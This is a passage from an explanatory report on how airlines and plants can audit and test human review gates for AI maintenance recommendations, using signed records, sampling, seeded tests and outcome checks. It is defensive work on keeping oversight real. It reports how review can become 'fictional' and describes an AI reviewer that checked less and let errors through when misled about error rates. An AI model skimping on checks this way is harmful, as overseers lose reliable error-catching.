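| No check on who calls the AI's tools | A separate review service that takes the reviewer's name from the login and checks their authority |
| Notes required only for rejections | A reason for every decision, so that approving isn't the easiest option |
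| Evidence that refers to data the software replaces at every update | A stored copy of what the reviewer saw |
| Bulk decisions on findings that the software rates as medium or low severity | Individual decisions wherever a mistake could hurt someone |
| "Deferred" as a final status | A time by which someone must decide |

The fourth row could cause problems within days. The software replaces its factory data each time it updates, and it keeps live sensor readings only for a limited period. An auditor who followed a reference from a six-month-old card might find newer values or nothing.

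Chethan tested how well the software found problems he planted in the simulated data, but not how well people reviewed the findings or whether anyone could alter the history. The table is a reasonable basis for a review screen, but without these additions it would be weak evidence in an investigation.

### Correcting a record without hiding the original

Append-only storage prevents people from fixing an old entry, so they have to add a new one that refers to it. If the debris reading for engine 2 turned out to have come at hour 12,398, the two entries would look like this:

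| Entry | Content | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| DECISION-88 | Inspect before hour 12,425 | Replaced by DECISION-91 |
| DECISION-91 | Inspect before hour 12,423, because the reading came at hour 12,398 | Current |

The software should derive the label "replaced" from the newer entry, because writing the label into the old entry would change that entry's content and break the chain. The screen should show the current version first, with the original readable one click away.

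A correction should state both when it was written and when the event it describes happened. A reviewer who remembers a week later that she also checked the oil filter can add this, but if the engine has failed in the meantime, an investigator needs to know that she added it after the failure. Only the reviewer should correct the reason she gave, though other people can add comments under their own names. After an accident, the operator should suspend all scheduled deletion of records for the equipment involved.

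### Keeping records readable after the system is gone

Some decision records, such as those for longer inspection intervals, have to outlast the software that created them.

The FAA wants operators to preserve the integrity of records when moving them to a new system, and suggests they may need to run both systems for a while. It also wants regular audits, for example once or twice a year, to verify that stored records and their backups are still accurate.

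Moving records to a new system can break a hash chain even if no information is lost. If the new system stores the deadline as "12425.0" instead of "12425", the hash changes and every record looks altered. The operator should keep the original text of each record unchanged and let the new system make a converted copy for searching. The first entry in the new chain can include the last hash of the old chain, so an auditor can check both as a single sequence.

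Each record should spell out the meaning of its reason code, because a reader in 2040 won't be able to tell what code 14 meant from the number alone. The archive also needs the signers' public keys and certificates so that an auditor can verify old signatures. If the operator encrypted the packets, it has to keep the decryption keys, because losing them would have the same effect as erasing the packets. It should also keep a description of the format and the checking program.

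Before the operator switches off the old system, someone should count the records in both systems, run the chain check on the new copy and open a sample without the old software. The sample should include rejections, corrections and large packets, since these are more likely to go wrong than simple approvals. If the operator sells an aircraft, the buyer will also need to open its records without the seller's software.

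If records are lost, the auditor shouldn't assume that they showed either compliance or a violation. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented case in which an email has no matching approval, and the approval log for that hour was lost when a company moved its storage. The missing log may have contained the approval, or there may never have been one. They conclude that the auditor can't determine whether the email broke the rules, and should report the lost log as a failure in its own right.

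## Checking whether the gate works

A complete set of signed decision records shows that reviewers made decisions, but they may still have approved most of the AI's wrong recommendations. An auditor therefore has to check both whether every recommendation that needed a decision got one and whether the decisions stopped mistakes. Records are largely enough for the first check, but the second needs tests.

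### Following the records in both directions

Before opening any records, the auditor should fix the period and write down what counts as an exception, such as a work order that went out before the decision. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse each oddity as it turns up. The audit then has five steps:

1. Take completed work orders and changed deadlines from the maintenance management system, and trace each one back to a decision.
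2. Take recommendations from the AI tool's own log, and trace each one forward to a finished job, a rejection, an expiry or a failed automatic check.
3. Look for gaps in the numbering of requests and decisions.
4. Reconstruct a few decisions from the records alone.
5. Interview the reviewers.

An auditor who traces work order 7010 back finds DECISION-88 and then the engine 2 recommendation. The auditor checks that the decision came before the work order, that the reviewer had the authority to make it that day, and that the engine, action and deadline match. Work orders often don't show whether they began with an AI recommendation, so the auditor should sample from all jobs on the equipment the tool covers. Many jobs without a decision will be scheduled services, but the others need an explanation.

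A rejected recommendation usually leaves no work order, so only forward tracing will find it. The auditor should check whether the reviewer gave a reason that another person can verify, and whether the rejection had any effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep human control but weaken it in practice, and suggests checking whether reviewers could alter outcomes. If a reviewer rejected a deferral and a planner postponed the repair anyway, the reviewer had no real authority.

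A gap in the numbering, such as a missing DECISION-96, can mean that someone deleted a record, but many databases also skip a number when an attempt to save fails. In that case, the error log should show a failure at about that time. A gap without a matching failure needs investigating.

About five decisions are enough for the reconstruction, including a rejection, an edit and an expired request. An engineer who had no part in them uses only the stored records to explain what the tool proposed, what the reviewer saw and why the reviewer decided as they did. If the engineer has to ask someone, the record is inadequate.

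Interviews can reveal things that no record contains, such as pressure from a manager or a habit of sharing passwords, but they are a poor way to find out how well people check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI programming agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, so they felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. Reviewers will nearly always say yes if an auditor asks "Do you check the manual?", so it is more useful to ask them to open a recent case and show how they found the limit.

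### How many cases to check

Suppose the auditor picks 60 decisions at random and finds no exceptions. If the true exception rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 clean cases would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. At 150 safety-relevant recommendations a month, a 5% rate would mean 90 faulty decisions a year.

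Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give doctors a shortcut for this calculation. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases and n is more than 30, the upper limit is about 3/n.

| Cases checked, with no exceptions | The true rate could still be up to about |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One exception among the 60 cases raises the limit to nearly 8%. The auditor shouldn't dismiss the exception as a one-off and replace it with another case.

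These figures hold only if the auditor draws the sample at random. A single sample can also miss rare but dangerous decisions. If the operator approved only 12 long deferrals for pressure vessels last year, the auditor should read all 12 and sample the rest of the decisions. More complicated sampling designs need expert help. *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) from GAO, the US government's audit office, says auditors should generally consult a sampling specialist when a procedure involves complex statistics.

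### Why the approval rate says little

Suppose reviewers decide on 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 (4%) are wrong, and approve 980 unchanged. They change or reject only 20, so at least 20 wrong recommendations take effect. The number is that low only if every objection is justified. If the reviewers rejected 20 recommendations at random, they would stop about one of the 40 wrong ones.

The same approval rate of 98% is consistent with very different situations:

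| Wrong recommendations among the 1,000 | Most that reviewers could have stopped | Fewest that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 |

In the first row, the tool is good and the reviewers may be careful. In the last row, the reviewers missed at least four out of five of the tool's mistakes. The operator can't tell which row applies without an estimate of the tool's error rate.

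It also can't fill the gap by assuming, say, that reviewers catch 90% of mistakes. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), human review "isn't a fixed safety multiplier" because detection depends on how common errors are, the reviewers' workload and incentives, and the information they receive.

A better method is to have independent engineers re-examine a random 200 of the 980 approved recommendations and all 20 that the reviewers changed or rejected, without knowing which are which. Suppose they find that 5 of the 200 and 15 of the 20 were mistakes. Five in 200 suggests about 25 among the 980, so the tool made about 40 mistakes in total and the reviewers stopped 15 of them, or 38%. Because the estimate depends on only 5 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Re-examining 220 recommendations at 20 minutes each takes 73 hours, so few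 operators will want to do it every month.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a deliberately wrong recommendation that the operator gives reviewers under safe conditions to see whether they catch it. Its advantage is that the operator already knows the right answer.

#### What airports have found

Airports have used this method for years. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software inserted a threat image into 2.9% of the bag images.

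The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. Officers found 79% of the items in the 1,184 tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. Officers who did well on the inserted images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so their scores on the images reflected some skill at finding real items. But officers caught a larger share of the inserted threats than of the real items, which suggests that scores on inserted images overstate how well people do in practice.

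The scores also needed many tests per officer to be reliable. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers and the rest from chance. That is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

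Over the four years, the officers' scores rose and differed less, so it took more tests to tell the officers apart. Some officers may have improved, while others may have remembered the images. Airports can limit this by replacing images that nearly everyone catches.

Some inserted images also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that in almost one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, and officers detected these threats more easily. They estimate that without such images, the share of missed threats at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The effect is small there, but it could be larger at a review gate. For example, if every test has a deadline exactly twice the manual's limit, reviewers will soon learn to look only for that.

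#### Running a test without endangering equipment

The test must be an extra case. Altering a real recommendation could hide a real warning. For the gate in the engine example, a test could run like this:

1. An engineer outside the review team copies an old, closed case and introduces one mistake, such as a wrong deadline or another engine's readings.
2. The engineer enters the case in a register that the reviewers can't see. The work order service refuses to issue a work order for anything in the register.
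3. As a second barrier, the stored request contains an equipment number that doesn't exist in the maintenance management system, although the screen shows a realistic one.
4. The reviewer receives the case without warning and decides.
5. The software immediately reveals that it was a test and shows the mistake, before the reviewer can phone the hangar or ground an aircraft.
6. The software labels the decision as a test and keeps it out of the equipment's history and the AI tool's training data.

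Engineers should first try the barriers in a test copy of the whole system. If the register is unavailable, the work order service should issue no work orders until the register is back or a person has confirmed that the case is real.

Some of the rules for airport tests in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) also suit a review gate. Officers get no sign that a test is coming, and only authorised people can manage the system. An officer should not normally see the same test image of a whole bag twice within 12 months. Software that automatically clears harmless bags must not clear the test images. A gate needs a similar exception, because its automatic checks might otherwise reject a deliberately wrong test recommendation before a reviewer sees it.

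Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. The person who runs the tests should delay one if a real case must be decided within a few hours. But if tests never take place on busy days, the results will only show how people review when they have plenty of time.

#### How often to test, and how to read the result

Five tests among 150 real recommendations a month would be close to the airport's rate and take reviewers less than two hours. After a year, the operator would have 60 results. If reviewers caught 54, the catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%. The operator could then rule out a catch rate of only 50%, but couldn't tell 85% from 93%.

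The tests provide even less information about individual reviewers. If six reviewers share the 60 tests, each sees 10 a year and would need ten years to reach the 100 that gave a moderately reliable score at the airport. An average officer there saw 345 in half a year. The operator should therefore use the tests mainly to judge the gate as a whole, and use practice sessions if it wants to assess one reviewer.

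The total can also hide a pattern. Suppose 15 of the 60 tests had wrong deadlines and all six misses were among them. The catch rate would be 60% for deadlines and 100% for everything else.

Tests may also change how people decide. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a laboratory baggage experiment in which misses rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Seeded tests make mistakes more common, so they could help reviewers stay alert. But in Chen and Howe's own experiments, which used simple images to imitate breast screening, inserting many extra targets did not clearly make people better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

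The participants were young adults without medical training. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, far above any sensible rate at a review gate. The operator should still check whether reviewers who catch more tests also reject more good advice, by inserting some correct recommendations that look unusual.

### Other signals and how they mislead

The software already collects other signals that can help operators decide where to investigate, but each can be misleading.

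#### Review time

A decision after 40 seconds is suspicious if reading the packet takes four minutes. Above that minimum, review time is a poor measure of care, because a long review may reflect careful work, a confusing screen or a phone call. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people with the extra targets searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds for the others, but there was only weak evidence that they were better at telling targets apart.

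Falling review times are also ambiguous. In a mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a sensible reviewer spends less time checking when the AI improves, but also when the reviewer wrongly believes it has improved. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they really did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. A manager who saw only the shorter times would have taken them as a sign of progress, though human reviewers may react differently from the AI model.

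#### Edits

Many edits could mean that reviewers are alert, that the tool is poor or that people are correcting its wording. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists correction rates among the things to verify, but warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight and recommends also reviewing individual cases. The operator should count only edits that change the equipment, action or deadline, and have an engineer read a sample, because some edits will have made the recommendation worse.

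#### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who each approve 98% of recommendations at random will agree 96% of the time, because both approve nearly everything. A more informative measure is how often both reviewers objected among the cases where at least one did. For the random reviewers, that would be about 1%.

Even real agreement between two reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which, when one person missed a target, a second person searching the same images tended to miss it too. At a gate, both reviewers may trust the same misleading graph.

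#### Later findings on the equipment

The best evidence is what technicians find when they open the machine. Someone looks at the part if a reviewer approves the repair, but often nobody does if the reviewer rejects it. A worn bearing can then run for months without failing, which makes the rejection look correct.

Inspecting a random sample of machines whose recommended repairs were rejected can reveal faults that breakdown records miss. Suppose a tool recommends 400 repairs in a year. Reviewers approve 300, and technicians find a real fault in 240 of them, or 80%. None of the 100 machines with rejected repairs breaks down, but the operator inspects a random 20 of them and finds faults in 8, which suggests about 40 faults among the 100. On that estimate, the tool was right in about 280 of 400 cases, or 70%, and about 40% of the rejections were mistaken.

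These inspections can often wait until the machine is open for another reason, if the equipment is safe in the meantime. An extra oil sample or vibration reading may be enough. The operator must not make the opposite comparison by leaving a random selection of approved safety repairs undone.

Approved repairs can also be misleading. Once technicians have replaced a bearing, nobody can find out whether it would have failed before the next inspection, so the technicians should at least record the old bearing's condition. Overall breakdown rates are no substitute for these records. In the truck fleet that Harris and Yellen studied, the rates hardly changed even though decisions had improved.

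### What to do with the results

When reviewers miss a seeded test, the operator should first look for real approvals with the same mistake, since some of the equipment they cover may still be running. The remedy then depends on the pattern of misses.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses far more than colleagues, in enough cases to rule out chance | A gap in knowledge or habit | Retrain, with practice cases |
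| Most misses come late in the shift or on busy days | Too many reviews | Reduce the load or add reviewers |
| Nearly everyone misses the same type of mistake | The packet hides the evidence | Change the packet, or add an automatic check |
| Dangerous mistakes still get through after these changes | The tool is wrong too often, or in ways people can't see | Withdraw the tool for that equipment |

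Retraining is the easiest response to order, so managers may choose it even when the cause is the workload. Research on airport security officers suggests that people can tire quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which officers under a high workload detected a smaller share of prohibited items after only ten minutes. The share fell by 2% at first and then faster. Maintenance reviews are slower and more varied, so the ten-minute figure doesn't apply to them, but the operator can compare its own results by hour and by queue length.

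Before the tests begin, the operator should decide what would make it withdraw the tool. For example, it might suspend the tool for an engine type if reviewers miss two dangerous seeded tests of the same type in a quarter. Without such a rule, the operator can always find a reason to wait for more data. After withdrawal, the operator has to return to the old inspection schedule, and people have to deal with any open alerts.

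### When the evidence justifies relaxing the gate

Unnecessary reviews take time and can also make reviewers less vigilant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which experts grew less vigilant when an automated system was reliably right, and recovered when its reliability varied. Moving safe cases out of the queue could therefore make reviewers better at judging the dangerous ones. However, a tool with a good record may fail on a new engine type or after an update, and the operator would then have fewer people practised at catching its mistakes.

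A high approval rate is no reason to relax the gate, since idle reviewers produce one too. The operator needs to know how often the tool is wrong, and how low that rate has to be depends on the harm. Lijo gives a formula for the error rate below which checking costs more time than it saves:

q = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find an existing error, c is the time later lost to a missed error, and R is the time to repair an error once found. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, q is about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below q takes 352 consecutive checked cases without an error.

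A missed maintenance error can lose the operator far more than ten hours. If the loss were 1,000 hours, the threshold would be about 0.008%, and the operator would need roughly 36,000 clean cases, which would take 20 years at 150 a month. A death can't be measured in hours. A good track record alone can therefore almost never justify dropping the review of a dangerous recommendation.

A change in circumstances can justify a lighter review. Suppose certain pump repairs have had a full review because no test run followed them. If the plant adds a test run with vibration readings, a short review may be enough, provided that:

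- independent engineers have checked a large random sample of these recommendations and found no dangerous mistakes
- the new test run has detected known faults in a trial
- the operator can still undo the action before it causes harm
- the evidence comes from the same model version and the same type of pump

After the change, the operator should still fully review a random 10% of these cases. It should go back to fully reviewing all of them after a single dangerous mistake or a major update to the model.

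*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an accountable person define in advance which harmless actions software may take without asking. The organisation would have to be able to reverse these actions in time, and would audit them afterwards. Under this rule, software could take extra vibration readings on its own but would need approval to postpone an inspection.

### The objection that review adds delay and little safety

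Serious evidence supports critics of human review. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It also warns that compulsory review can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that needing independent checks doesn't necessarily mean needing human ones. Ordinary code can compare a deadline with the manual's limit without the risk of errors from fatigue.

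Much of this is right, and an operator should use automatic checks wherever they work. But an operator usually doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI will be better on a particular case. The average also covers many tasks unlike maintenance, and it doesn't measure how severe the remaining mistakes are. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on human oversight uses artificial tasks and indirect measures. An airline therefore can't learn from published studies whether its own reviewers are any good.

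The best way to check the gate is to measure both the safety it adds and the delay it causes. Suppose 4% of the 150 safety-relevant recommendations a month are wrong, which makes 6, and reviewing all 150 takes 50 hours. If reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, they stop about 5 a month, with roughly 10 hours of review for each. That seems worthwhile for mistakes that could hurt someone. If they catch 10%, each stopped mistake takes about 83 hours of review, and more than 5 a month still get through. In both cases, good recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject count against the gate.

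The decision on the engine 2 recommendation took 12 hours, but the reviewer spent only 21 minutes of that time on it. The airline could shorten the delay by having a reviewer on call at night.

If the catch rate stays low after the operator has improved the packet and reduced the load, the critics are right about that gate. Removing the gate would still let the same wrong recommendations take effect, and they would do so faster. The operator should stop using the tool for the decisions that gate covers until a better independent check exists.
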